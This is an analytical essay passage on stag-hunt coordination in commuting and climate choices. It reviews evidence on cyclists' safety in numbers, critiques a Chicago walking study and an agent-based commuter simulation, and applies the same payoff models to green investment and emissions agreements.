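Comparing seasons can get round this, because the number of cyclists changes a lot between winter and summer while the streets stay much the same. *Safety in numbers for cyclists* (Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison in Oslo. According to BikeRadar's *Here's why you're less likely to be hit by a car*, cyclists had fewer near misses in June than in April, and video showed fewer conflicts with cars in September than in June. Near misses rose again later in the summer, when many inexperienced cyclists were on the roads.

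Accident records for Oslo showed that collisions increased less in spring than accidents involving only a bicycle. Ice can't explain this, since it mainly causes falls and should make bicycle-only accidents relatively more common in winter. Darkness might explain it, because drivers see cyclists less well in winter, but the Oslo study is still some of the better evidence that cyclists protect one another.

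#### Explanations that don't need careful drivers

Falls and other crashes that involve only one bicycle are a useful check on Jacobsen's explanation. *An international review of the frequency of single-bicycle crashes* found that 60% to 95% of cyclists admitted to hospital or treated in emergency departments were hurt in such crashes. Injuries from these crashes also rise less than proportionally as cycling increases, although this was statistically significant only for hospital admissions and not for deaths. More careful drivers can't explain this, because no driver is involved, but smoother paths or more practised cyclists could. They might also explain part of the fall in collisions.

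Riding in groups may also contribute. Ten cyclists who cross a junction together may meet only one turning car, whereas ten who cross separately may meet one each. Researchers have reproduced the power law in a computer simulation that kept the number of cars constant while raising bicycles from 9% to 35% of all vehicles. When they spread the bicycles more thinly, the relationship came closer to a straight line. So a new cyclist may protect others on the same road at the same hour but not those on the other side of town.

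*Cycling injury risk in London* reports that London roads with more cyclists had a lower injury risk, even after researchers accounted for features such as the speed limit. The paper suggests that either geometry or driver behaviour could be responsible. Which one it is doesn't matter to a commuter deciding whether to cycle, as long as other cyclists cause the lower risk.

#### What happened when e-scooters arrived

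The closest thing to the twenty-town experiment happened by accident, when some English districts introduced rental electric scooters. The scooters put more small, slow vehicles on the road without requiring new cycle lanes. Edwards, De Vocht and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of bicycle collisions and 'safety in numbers'*, compared 41 districts with these schemes to 41 similar districts without them. After the schemes began, the rate of bicycle collisions was 22% lower than in the comparison districts during the peak of the pandemic, and 13% lower afterwards.

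This is stronger evidence than another comparison between cycling cities and driving cities, but it leaves two doubts. First, some cyclists may have switched to scooters, leaving fewer bicycles to hit. AlphaGalileo's *Electric scooter schemes reduce bicycle collisions by 20%, study suggests* partly answers this by reporting that adding scooter collisions to the count did not change the result. Second, the schemes were not assigned at random, so the councils that wanted scooters may also have been improving their streets. Yoav Ben-Shlomo, one of the researchers, said they needed more data to be sure the effect was real.

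Cyclists probably make one another somewhat safer, especially where there are few of them. But the usual estimate of 0.4 describes differences between places, and cyclists themselves probably cause only part of those differences.

### When more cyclists make cycling worse

A commuter's payoff depends on how dangerous cycling feels, and few commuters read injury statistics. A real safety benefit would not encourage people to cycle unless they noticed it.

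In the four largest Dutch cities, more cyclists can make cycling feel more dangerous. *Exploring the relationship between cyclists' perceived unsafety, crash risk, and exposure* (Uijtdewilligen, Ulak and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability of a crash on each road with the probability that a cyclist would call it unsafe. As the number of cyclists grew, the probability of a crash stayed fairly low at first and then rose more steeply. The sense of danger rose faster than the probability of a crash.

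Their measure of risk is the probability that a bicycle crash occurs, which can rise with the number of cyclists even when each of them is safer, so the rise alone doesn't contradict Jacobsen. The steepening is more informative, and the researchers took it as a hint that busy Dutch roads have gone beyond the range where safety in numbers applies. According to *On Cycling Risk and Discomfort* (2019), bicycle accidents in the centre of Zürich also grew faster than bicycle use, so b there was above 1. Cyclists caused most of those accidents.

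Older cyclists and women are especially likely to feel unsafe among many other cyclists, according to the University of Twente's *Increase in cycling accidents and accident risks of cyclists in big cities* (2024), a summary of Uijtdewilligen's doctoral thesis. Separated tracks had the best safety record of any type of cycling route, but felt the least safe when crowded. One more cyclist may therefore slightly discourage the next in a city like Amsterdam, though this is unlikely in a town where hardly anyone cycles.

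### Walking in Chicago

Safety is only one way people can influence each other's travel. They may also copy their neighbours, or feel less odd doing something that others do. In *Strategic Complementarities and Coordination Failures in Urban Active Transport*, Mansourihanis and Wang (2026) tried to measure all kinds of influence together. They studied walking rather than cycling, in all 33,054 census blocks in Chicago.

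Mansourihanis and Wang assumed that the appeal of walking to work depends on how many neighbours walk, and on density, safety, land use and how easily people can reach places. They estimated the weight of each factor using logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Neighbours' walking mattered more than all the other factors combined. They then used the weights to calculate the Nash equilibria for each block and compared these with how people actually travelled.

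Only 6.5% of blocks were at an equilibrium. In about 31%, conditions favoured walking, but the researchers judged that a failure to coordinate was holding it back. Another 63% were moving towards everyone driving. Mansourihanis and Wang concluded that walking spreads by social contagion, and that a city should concentrate its spending on a few areas until each has enough walkers for walking to sustain itself there.

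If this were right, it would be the best evidence yet for treating a choice like cycling as a stag hunt. But the method can't easily distinguish neighbours' influence from the effects of shared surroundings. Suppose that 30% of people walk to work in every block near the city centre and 5% do so everywhere else, and that nobody cares what the neighbours do. In a regression that leaves out distance from the centre, neighbours' walking will still strongly predict a person's own. Including density, land use and similar factors helps, but no list is complete. Shade, parking rules and the cost of keeping a car also affect whole streets at a time. Whatever the researchers fail to measure will affect the neighbours too, so its effect will appear in the regression as the neighbours' influence.

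People who like walking may also choose to live where walking is easy, so neighbours may have similar habits without influencing each other. If they do influence each other, the influence runs in both directions, which makes its size harder to estimate. Economists call this the reflection problem, because an observer who sees only a person and their mirror image moving together can't tell which is causing the movement.

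A more basic question is how the Chicago study assigned commuters to blocks. Its commuting data come from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau publishes that survey's results for block groups, which contain many blocks, but not for single blocks. If every block received its group's figure, neighbouring blocks in the same group would have identical shares of walkers because of how the researchers prepared the data, and this could easily look like contagion in the regression. Anyone who wants to use the Chicago estimate should first find out which method the study used.

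The model also puts 93.5% of blocks out of equilibrium, which is awkward for an equilibrium model because Chicago's neighbourhoods have had decades to reach equilibrium. The blocks may really be in transition, as Mansourihanis and Wang believe, or the model may have put the equilibria in the wrong places. Later surveys could help to decide between these explanations. If the model is right, walking should decline in the 63% of blocks that it classifies as moving towards driving, and faster than in similar blocks elsewhere.

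To separate influence from surroundings, a researcher needs something that changes how some people travel without changing the streets or who lives on them. For example, if an employer started paying its staff to cycle, the researcher could look at their neighbours who work elsewhere and get no money. If those neighbours then cycled more than the neighbours of people at other firms, influence would be the likely reason. The Dutch experiment on cars and trains had a similar advantage, because the researchers decided what each subject would read about other commuters, but the subjects were only imagining their journeys.

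### Separation from traffic

Cycling might also become common simply because people can do it away from cars. More than a decade before Jacobsen's paper, the economist Michael Everett looked for "mass" cycling, meaning at least 10% of trips, in American college towns (*The Determinants of Mass Bicycle Commuting Revisited*, 1990). Seven colleges seemed to have it despite fast, busy roads nearby. When Everett visited or wrote to them, he learned that the students mostly used side streets, pavements and quiet campus roads. He found no school with mass cycling where busy main roads were the only way in.

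Everett then asked 100 students in Johnson City, Tennessee, whether they would cycle to class if it were quick, safe and under two miles. The 78 who said that they might or would then rated ten local roads from 1 (would not cycle there) to 5 (would). Everett's formula for the average rating was

6.12 − 0.0022 × (cars per lane per hour) − 0.076 × (speed in miles per hour).

An extra 10 miles per hour put students off about as much as an extra 345 cars per lane per hour. The rating dropped to 3, or "maybe", at around 300 cars per lane per hour and 33 miles per hour. Experienced cyclists gave nearly the same answers as everyone else. These are stated intentions from one town where few people cycled, so the exact figures don't apply elsewhere. But the students were reacting to cars, and Everett got a clear result without mentioning other cyclists.

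Quiet routes alone were not enough to get most students cycling. At schools with good access, where cycling was faster than driving and most students lived nearby, an average of only 18% cycled, and at seven of these schools fewer than 10% did.

Recent studies also suggest that separation is important. In *Why cities with high bicycling rates are safer for all road users*, Marshall and Ferenchak examined more than 17,000 deaths and 77,000 severe injuries in twelve large American cities over thirteen years to find out whether the cyclists themselves or the streets made some cities safer. Ferenchak and Marshall (2024) summarised the earlier finding in *Traffic safety for all road users*, writing that safety was not strongly related to how much people cycled and that cycling infrastructure may have mattered more. They allowed that other differences between the cities might have hidden an effect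 of the number of cyclists. Both studies were also about the safety of everyone on the road. The later one covered fourteen smaller cities, where too few cyclists had died for their deaths to be analysed separately.

*How does hourly variation in exposure to cyclists and motorised vehicles* found that extra motor traffic in a Dutch city increased bicycle crashes more on shared roads and painted lanes than on roads with separate cycle tracks.

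*Cycling in New York, London, Paris, and Berlin* (Buehler, Pucher and colleagues, 2026) describes four cities where cycling grew and became safer while governments built more separated lanes. Air Quality News' *Post-pandemic cycling boom shows safety in numbers* quotes Buehler crediting both the growth in cycling and the lanes. The power law gives a rough estimate of how much safer the growth alone could have made cycling. If b is 0.4, cycling would have to grow to five times its original level to cut deaths per trip by 62% without other changes. The table compares the growth required in each city with the actual growth in cycling's share of trips.

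| City | Fall in deaths per trip, 2005–2023 | Growth in cycling required if b = 0.4 | Growth in cycling's share of trips, 1990–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 88% | 34 times | 28 times |
| London | 82% | 17 times | 4 times |
| New York | 62% | 5 times | 5 times |
| Berlin | 37% | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |

The last column overstates how much safety in numbers could explain, because it starts fifteen years before the fall in deaths. Even so, safety in numbers can't explain the fall in London, and could explain the fall in Paris only if the total number of trips had also grown. It might explain much of the fall in New York and Berlin. The comparison is only approximate, because cyclist deaths in a single city are few enough for chance to matter, and better emergency care would also lower them.

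In the commuter table, a separated lane raises S, the payoff for cycling alone, and so lowers the trust threshold. If S rises above 2, a commuter will cycle whatever the other commuter does. Good lanes can therefore make cycling common by making other people's choices matter less, so a high cycling rate doesn't by itself show that a city has solved a stag hunt.

If political support from cyclists gets cycle lanes built, one person's cycling encourages another's, but the effect takes years and depends on the town council. A study that compares only streets with equally good lanes will miss this effect. Leaving it out is reasonable in a model of what happens next month, but not in one that runs to 2050.

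### What a modeller can assume

*A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed*, a study of Oslo, includes safety in numbers in its model while accepting that nobody has established the cause. This is fair if the modeller also tests weaker versions of the effect. For a town with little cycling, it is reasonable to run the model with b at 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and to distrust any conclusion that holds only at 0.4. The value of b can determine whether there is a tipping point. If the invented city had the same level of danger at 5% cycling but a b of 0.8, driving would always be the better choice.

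No published figure can replace local measurement of how much neighbours influence cycling. A modeller should start by assuming no influence and add it only if local evidence supports it. The modeller should also measure the speed and volume of traffic on the routes people use, and how safe people feel there when the route is empty and when it is full of other cyclists.

A town that opens a separated cycle lane has a good opportunity to measure whether cyclists encourage others to cycle. Many people whose routes don't include the lane will have neighbours or colleagues who start using it. If those people take up cycling sooner than similar people without such neighbours or colleagues, the lane itself can't be the direct reason.

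## Simulating commuters on a network

A curve for a whole city leaves out who each commuter's neighbours and friends are. A modeller can include them with an agent-based simulation, a computer program in which many imaginary people, called agents, react to one another by following a few simple rules.

Malavalli and colleagues built a network simulation of commuters to find out how a city could keep its new cyclists after a setback, using the payoffs from the commuter table. In one result, linking cyclists to one another raised the share of cyclists from 55% to 72%, but an intervention on 30 well-connected agents then cut it to 12%. According to the simulation's formulas, though, most of these agents had hardly changed how often they cycled.

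### The agents and their two networks

The simulation has 500 agents, each with a strategy, s, which is its probability of cycling. The starting strategies are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Malavalli and colleagues sort the agents into four profiles: "highly trusting" (s above 0.75), "trusting" (0.5 to 0.75), "distrusting" (0.25 to 0.5) and "highly distrusting" (below 0.25).

Every agent belongs to a physical network and a social one. The physical network links agents who live within a fixed distance of each other, in clusters that represent neighbourhoods. In each round, or epoch, an agent plays the commuter game with all its neighbours in the physical network.

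The social network represents friends and online contacts. It is a Barabási–Albert network, which grows one agent at a time, and each new agent is more likely to link to agents who already have many links. A few agents therefore become hubs, while most have only a few contacts. Agents influence each other through this network but don't play the game on it.

The simulation multiplies each payoff by 0.8^d, where d is the distance between the two agents, on the idea that a car next door bothers a cyclist more than one across town. The table's payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.6 and 0 at a distance of 1, and about 1.5, 1 and 0 at a distance of 3. All four payoffs shrink by the same factor, so the trust threshold for any pair is still 2/3, but close neighbours contribute more to an agent's total.

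### Two ways to change strategy

After each epoch, every agent adjusts its strategy by one of two rules. With a probability of 0.7 it conforms, moving 1% of the way towards m, the average strategy of its physical neighbours and social contacts:

new s = s + 0.01 × (m − s).

Otherwise it moves 1% of the way towards b, the strategy of whichever physical neighbour earned the highest total payoff:

new s = s + 0.01 × (b − s).

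For example, an agent with a strategy of 0.40 whose contacts average 0.60 would conform by moving to 0.402. Closing half the gap would take 69 such steps, or about 100 epochs. The simulation stops once no agent has changed for 20 epochs, or after 1,500 epochs at most.

Conforming in this way draws agents together. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, explains the standard result for people who repeatedly average one another's opinions. If influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, then under mild conditions they all end up with the same opinion, which is a weighted average of their initial opinions. When links are mutual and count equally, as they do here, each person's weight is proportional to their number of links.

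The conformity rule therefore favours neither cycling nor driving. On its own, it would pull 500 random strategies with an average near 0.5 close to 0.5. Only the other rule, copying the neighbour with the highest payoff, can shift the city towards cycling or driving.

### Stress, energy and resilience

Malavalli and colleagues borrowed the idea from physics that systems tend to settle into low-energy states and stay there. In their model, energy is stress, the discomfort of behaving differently from other people. An agent's stress is the sum of the squared differences between its strategy and those of its contacts. For example, an agent at 0.6 with contacts at 0.5 and 0.8 has a stress of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The city's energy is the sum of all agents' stress.

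They used stability to indicate how low the energy is. Stability equals 1 minus the average distance between each agent's s and its m, so a city has a stability of 1 if every agent matches the average of its contacts.

To measure resilience, they disturbed the city and compared everyone's strategy before and after. If δ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, the resilience score is

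e^(−δ).

A city that doesn't change at all scores 1, and larger changes bring the score closer to 0.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, Malavalli and colleagues let 25 random cities settle, measured their stability, and disturbed each one in four ways. They pushed hubs towards driving, created links between drivers who had a contact in common, deleted random social links, and removed random agents from the social network. More stable cities tended to be more resilient to all four. For every disturbance except the new links between drivers, stability explained about 65% of the variance in resilience. This figure is imprecise because there were only 25 cities, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 83%.

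The definitions probably account for some of this correlation. In a city with low stability, many agents are still far from the average of their contacts, so the conformity rule will keep moving them even without a disturbance. The resilience score counts that movement as damage. Running an undisturbed copy of each city would show how much of the change the disturbance caused.

The second experiment tested the Connect People Intervention, a method from social work, as a way of increasing cycling. The simulation proposed links between cyclists (agents with s above 0.5) who had a contact in common, and each pair accepted with a probability of 15%. In a second version, called stable, the simulation proposed a link only if it would reduce the agents' stress. Malavalli and colleagues then set the strategies of the 30 biggest hubs to 0.3 and let the effects spread.

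| Links proposed | Cyclists at the start | After linking | After the push on hubs | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between any eligible cyclists | 55.2% | 72% | 12.2% | 0.42 |
| Only those that reduce stress | 55.2% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 0.82 |

Malavalli and colleagues concluded that an intervention should avoid raising a city's energy, because it can then achieve almost as much and lose far less in a setback. The stable version did better in this comparison, but its final 55.4% is only one agent more than the city had before the intervention, so it also lost nearly all of its gain. They also didn't report how the same push would have affected the city without new links.

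The stable version may have done better simply because it adds fewer links. New links give cyclists more influence, but they can also turn some cyclists into bigger hubs, and the push targeted the biggest hubs. To rule this out, a modeller could add the same number of links in both versions, choosing them at random in one and by stress in the other.

The test for a stable link is also puzzling. By the printed formula, no new link can reduce an agent's stress when it forms, because it adds a squared difference, which is never negative. The test makes more sense if it concerns the distance between s and m. For example, if an agent at 0.6 has four contacts who average 0.5, a new contact at 0.7 raises that average to 0.54, closer to the agent's own strategy. If the four contacts already averaged 0.6, a new one at 0.9 would raise the average to 0.66, further from the agent's strategy.

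#### How far the agents moved

The fall from 72% to 12.2% means that at least 299 of the 500 agents crossed from above 0.5 to below it. A resilience score of 0.42 corresponds to a δ of 0.87. Even if those 299 agents accounted for all the change, they moved by only about 0.05 on average (as a root mean square, which gives large moves extra weight). At most 75 of them could have started above 0.6, so the intervention had left many of the city's agents just above the 0.5 cut-off.

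The average change across all 500 agents was at most 0.04, so the share of journeys made by bicycle fell by less than four percentage points, while the share of "cyclists" fell by almost 60.

When agents have similar strategies, a small change in the hubs' strategies can turn cyclists into "drivers". If 30 hubs had a fifth of all the links and each lowered its strategy by 0.2, averaging would eventually lower everyone's strategy by about 0.04. An agent at 0.52 would fall to 0.48 and count as a "driver", though it would still cycle almost every other day.

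The two measures can also rank outcomes in opposite orders:

| Change in all 500 agents | Cyclists before | Cyclists after | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.51 to 0.49 | 100% | 0% | 0.64 |
| From 0.9 to 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The score also depends on the size of the city. With 5,000 agents instead of 500, the change in the first row would score 0.24, even though each agent's s changed by the same amount. A modeller could avoid both problems by reporting the average of s, which is the expected share of journeys by bicycle.

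Malavalli and colleagues also compared the two versions of the intervention in five runs with random disturbances. The averages they printed do not match the scores of those runs:

| Disturbance | Links proposed | Printed average | Average of the five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links deleted | Any | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Random links deleted | Stable | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Random agents cut out | Any | 0.78 | 0.74 |
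| Random agents cut out | Stable | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The mistake doesn't reverse the result. The stable version scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons and tied in the other three. But the differences are small, and when links are deleted, most of the advantage comes from a single run.

### Does the stag hunt matter?

If agents responded only to the payoffs, a city with random strategies would be unlikely to stay evenly split. Driving is risk-dominant, so it is the better choice for an agent whose neighbours cycle half the time. If each agent had ten equally close neighbours and made the better choice, only about 3% would have neighbours who cycled often enough, on average, to make cycling worthwhile. The rest would drive, and soon everyone would, except in an occasional neighbourhood where enough agents happened to cycle at the start.

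The simulated city instead settled at 55% cyclists. Malavalli and colleagues chose the settings to produce a nearly even split so that an intervention would have room to work. This is reasonable for testing interventions, but it means the split isn't a prediction of the stag hunt.

The outcome is also poor by the payoffs in the commuter table. If everyone cycles with the same probability s, the average payoff per game, ignoring distance, is 3s² + 2(1 − s). When s is between 0 and 2/3, this is less than 2, the payoff if everyone drove. At s = 0.52 it is 1.77. An intervention that gets everyone just above 0.5 would count as a complete success in the simulation, but cyclists would still meet drivers in almost half of their games.

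#### Who counts as best paid

The payoffs enter the simulation only when agents copy the neighbour with the highest total payoff. This rule is flawed because agents with more neighbours play more games, which raises their totals. When neighbours cycle half the time, an agent with s at 0.48 gets 1.76 per game and one with s at 0.52 gets 1.74. One extra neighbour easily outweighs this difference of about 1%, so once strategies have bunched together, agents will mostly copy whichever neighbour has the most connections.

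Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the table would leave the game and its trust threshold unchanged. But most of the totals would become negative, and the agents with the most neighbours would now tend to have the lowest totals. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) warns of the same problem in its own simulation, where agents also added up their payoffs and some had far more neighbours than others. Using the average payoff per game would fix the problem.

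#### Conformity can make different games look alike

Conformity is a motive separate from the payoffs. In the stag hunt, a commuter cycles with others because their presence makes cycling better, whereas a conformist copies them and would drive just as readily if they drove.

Peña and colleagues studied a stronger kind of conformity, in which agents either cooperate or defect and conformists copy the local majority. If a share α of all imitation is conformist, and anyone can meet anyone, the tipping point is

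(g(P − S) + α) / (g(R − T + P − S) + 2α),

where g is (1 − α) divided by the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. With α at 0.7, all four types of game have a tipping point, including three that have none without conformity:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Without conformity | With 70% conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Tipping point at 67% | Tipping point at 53% |
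| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | Everyone drives | Tipping point at 57% |
| Chicken | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | Half cycle | Tipping point at 50% |
| Harmony | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | Everyone cycles | Tipping point at 35% |

A simulation with this much conformity can thus produce two stable states whether or not commuters are in a stag hunt. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) explain in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* that copying the majority is like playing a coordination game in which the only reward is for matching other people, so adding enough conformity to any game turns it into a coordination game.

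In the stag hunt, conformity moves the tipping point towards one half, which makes cycling easier to establish. Skyrms (2005), in *Dynamics of Conformist Bias*, found this effect in the deer and hare version, but also described another coordination game in which conformity makes the better outcome harder to reach. Skyrms concluded that conformity is not the same as group solidarity.

A minority who respond to payoffs can still have a large effect on whether a population cooperates. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. When everyone conformed, the whole population ended up either cooperating or defecting, at random. But when 81% conformed and the rest copied better-paid neighbours, cooperation took over almost completely, even with a large temptation to defect. Conformists kept groups of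 cooperators together, and the others helped those groups grow.

The 30% of updates that depend on payoffs could in principle have determined the outcome for the simulated commuters. Malavalli and colleagues said their findings hold for any city where agents conform more than half the time, but they reported results only for agents that conform 70% of the time.

### Trust and the choice between two stable cities

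The simulation's profiles are named after trust, but they describe how often an agent cycles. In the commuter table, trust is a belief about other people, which can easily differ from how often someone cycles. A commuter whose trust falls just short of the threshold should always drive, and one who loves cycling may cycle every day while expecting everyone else to drive.

A simulation of trust needs separate numbers for what each agent expects of others and what it does. The agent could raise or lower its expectation after seeing how its neighbours travelled. Neumann and colleagues measured both expectations and choices in their laboratory stag hunt, and people's choices did not always match their stated beliefs. A simulation with only one number per agent would not show whether an intervention reassured people or just made them copy cyclists.

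The energy measure has a similar limitation. If every agent always drives, nobody differs from their contacts, so the energy is zero and the stability is 1. The same is true if everyone always cycles, or if everyone cycles half the time. Low energy may indicate that a city will stay as it is, but it does not show whether that is desirable. A government trying to get people out of their cars may first need to make the present state less resilient.

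The payoffs make the two equilibria differ in resilience. If the tipping point is two thirds of people cycling, a city where everyone cycles can recover as long as fewer than a third switch to driving. A city where everyone drives will return to driving unless more than two thirds switch to cycling. By this measure, the all-driving city is twice as resilient. With the 70% conformity in Peña and colleagues' formula, the tipping point is 53%, so the two cities are almost equally resilient.

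This measure of resilience depends on whether a city returns to where it was, while the score from Malavalli and colleagues measures how far it has moved. Their push on hubs was also brief. The score of 0.82 after the stable intervention implies that the 30 hubs ended up within about 0.04 of their original strategies, on average, so they must have drifted back after the push ended. A lasting change, such as a permanent cut in the price of petrol, would be a harder test.

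### Checking a simulation of this kind

The quickest way to check whether the stag hunt is producing a simulation's results is to replace its payoffs, first with those of a prisoner's dilemma and then with payoffs that are all equal. If the results barely change, the stag hunt isn't producing them. Adding the same amount to every payoff should make no difference, and if it does, the rule for comparing agents needs fixing.

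Running the simulation without conformity is just as important. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) reports simulations of stag hunts in which agents make the best reply to their neighbours. The shape of most networks had little influence, but both choices could survive side by side on networks with tight communities. A city may therefore keep some cycling neighbourhoods without anyone conforming, so a modeller should see how much clustering alone can explain before adding another motive.

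Experiments offer some guidance about which rules are realistic. *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014) cites prisoner's dilemma experiments on networks suggesting that people don't use most of the rules found in simulations. In a laboratory coordination game in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, 96% of decisions were the best reply to what others had just done. Commuters may still conform, since the best reply in a coordination game is often to do what most neighbours do. They also have no screen showing their payoffs, and may look to other people for guidance. But the assumption of 70% conformity needs evidence.

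People also differ in how much they conform, as agents do in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026). Some people who seem to be conforming may just be acting out of habit. Adam and Gaudou included habits in *An agent-based model of modal choice with perception biases and habits* (2024) because people are slow to give up their cars even when they are worried about the climate. A habitual driver won't necessarily start cycling when the neighbours do.

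A single run shows only one possible outcome. The comparison of the two interventions under the push on hubs comes from one city that began close to an even split, where chance matters most. In Peña and colleagues' simulations with hubs and conformity, changing the initial share of cooperators from 45% to 55% could completely change the outcome. Runs with identical settings sometimes ended in full cooperation and sometimes in full defection, so an average of 50% could describe a result that never occurred. Peña and colleagues did 50 runs for each setting, and Szolnoki and Perc averaged the results of 400. A modeller should publish the spread of results along with the average.

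Kaaronen and Strelkovskii (2020), in *Cultural Evolution of Sustainable Behaviors*, did more extensive tests on a simulation that includes cycling. Their agents form habits, learn from one another, and respond to how many opportunities for green behaviour, such as cycle lanes, their surroundings offer. The researchers tried 101 starting levels of opportunity, with 30 runs each, and found a tipping point when about half of the opportunities were green. The tipping point remained when they varied the other settings together in 300 near-random combinations. Greener starting attitudes had a less reliable effect, because agents with few opportunities to act on them often behaved no better.

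Kaaronen and Strelkovskii also compared the simulation with Copenhagen, where driving was about four times as common as cycling in 1970, but cycling had almost caught up by 2018. With suitable settings, the simulation produced a similar pattern. They acknowledged that nobody has reliable figures for some of those settings, such as how quickly people learn from each other, so they chose values that fitted the record. Matching a record this way is a fairly easy test to pass. The equations that closely fitted Stockholm's cycling record had no tipping point. A harder test would be to fit a simulation to the first half of a city's record and see whether it predicts the second half better than a straight line does.

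## Applying the model to climate action and green investment

We can test whether an environmental choice is a stag hunt by asking the people making it two questions: would you do it if everyone else did, and would you do it if nobody else did? An investor, a government and a holidaymaker may answer differently, even if all three are worried about climate change, because the answers depend largely on who benefits when others cooperate.

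### Green investment as a stag hunt

Mielke and Steudle (2017), in *Green investment and coordination failure*, modelled investors who choose between an established "brown" technology and a new "green" one. They introduce the stag hunt with the same four payoffs as the commuter table, and then build a game for any number of investors. Each of n investors puts one unit of money into one of the technologies. If m of them choose green, the payoffs are:

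- **Green:** g + γm/n
- **Brown:** b + β(n − m)/n

Here g and b are the net returns that don't depend on other investors. The numbers γ and β measure how much each technology gains from being widely used, for example because unit costs fall as production grows. Mielke and Steudle assume that b is larger than g, because the brown technology is mature, and that γ is larger than β, because the green one still needs to spread.

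In their example, g is 4, b is 8, γ is 7 and β is 2. With three investors, each one's payoffs are:

| | Both others choose green | One chooses each | Both others choose brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose green** | 11.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| **Choose brown** | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The game has two equilibria, one where all three investors choose green and get 11 each, and one where all three choose brown and get 10 each. Brown is safer because it never pays less than 8.7, while green can pay as little as 6.3. Choosing green is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 61% likely to do the same.

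With 101 investors, the threshold is 67%. It rises because an investor's own money is now a tiny part of the total. But it stays far below the near-certainty that Hume's thousand neighbours would have needed, because each extra green investor helps a little and no single one can ruin the result. For a large group, the threshold is approximately

p* = (b − g + β) / (γ + β).

A subsidy for green investment raises g. In the example with 101 investors, a subsidy of 1 lowers the threshold from 67% to about 55%, and a subsidy of 1.5 lowers it to about 50%. A subsidy of about 6 would make green the better choice even for an investor who expected no one else to choose it.

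Mielke and Steudle also suggest changing what investors expect of each other, through social norms, public commitments by leading firms and the way people talk about the problem. They suspect that describing climate change as a prisoner's dilemma makes investors expect others to keep making brown investments. A feed-in tariff, which guarantees a price for renewable electricity, could both raise g and give investors a reason to think that others will join. That guarantee seems a firmer basis for expecting others to invest than hopeful talk does. However, the model can't show how strongly any of these measures would affect expectations, and its numbers are only illustrative.

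### When others share the benefit or the damage

The model assumes that only green investors gain when the green technology spreads. This assumption is as important here as the similar one about cycling is in the commuter table. But if early buyers make solar panels cheaper, someone who waits can also buy them at the lower price. Mielke and Steudle acknowledge in a footnote that this kind of learning, where one firm's investment makes every firm more productive, has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

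The model also leaves out pollution. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi, in *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, point out that the model rules out a prisoner's dilemma from the start. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone brown investor would do better than if everyone were green, but investors would do better if all were green than if all were brown. In this model, brown investors do better the more of them there are. If a lone brown investor did better than in an all-green world, investors would do better still in an all-brown world, which contradicts the second condition of a prisoner's dilemma.

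Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi therefore assumed that each brown investor causes damage that everyone shares equally. In an invented example, g is 4, γ is 3, b is 8 and each brown investor causes damage of 2.5. If everyone chooses green, each investor gets 7. With two investors, someone who switches to brown bears half the damage and gets 6.75, so the game is a stag hunt. With three, someone who switches to brown causes the same damage but bears only a third of it and gets 7.17, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

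In a large group, each polluter bears almost none of the damage they cause, so the amount of damage hardly affects their choice. Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi found that the cost of the green technology then determines which game investors face. If it is cheaper than the polluting technology, everyone chooses it. If it is somewhat more expensive, they face a coordination game, and if it is much more expensive, a prisoner's dilemma.

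Some have doubted that green technology is usually cheap enough, since people adopt brown technologies because they cost less. For electricity, this argument is getting weaker. According to CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, renewable energy is already the cheapest option in some regions. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, argue that policies in one place lower the price of renewables elsewhere, so the prisoner's dilemma no longer describes the problem well. Where green power is cheaper whatever others do, investors are in a harmony game and don't need to trust each other. The game that fits can differ between technologies, so a modeller should test each separately.

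Some economists still start from free-riding. *Investing for tomorrow* (Ushchev and Wolff, 2026) treats green investment as a public good that investors pay for privately, and allows investors to differ in wealth and patience. In its model, long-term investors tend to hold a larger share of their portfolios in green bonds. Differences in patience can therefore explain some differences in green investment, even without differences in trust.

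### Climate agreements

Countries face similar choices when they negotiate over emissions. CORE Econ's textbook compares two games between China and the United States, in which each country either restricts its emissions or carries on as usual. It ranks the four outcomes for each country without giving them numbers:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict (R) | Good | Best |
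| Carry on while the other restricts (T) | Best | Good |
| Both carry on (P) | Bad | Bad |
| Restrict while the other carries on (S) | Worst | Worst |

The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game differ only in how each country ranks its top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries carry on as usual. The coordination game is a stag hunt, so it has a second equilibrium where both restrict emissions. CORE Econ warns that the countries may still get stuck in the equilibrium where neither does if each expects the other to behave as it has in the past.

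How much trust a country needs depends on how much it values each of these outcomes, not only on how it ranks them. Suppose the best outcome is worth 4, the bad one 2 and the worst 1. If the good outcome is worth 3, the trust threshold is 50%. If it is worth 3.9, the threshold is 91%, because the country would be almost as happy to let the other country do the work.

A third game is chicken, because both countries do worst if neither restricts its emissions, which risks a catastrophe. Each country would restrict its emissions if it were sure that the other never would, so each has a reason to wait for the other to act.

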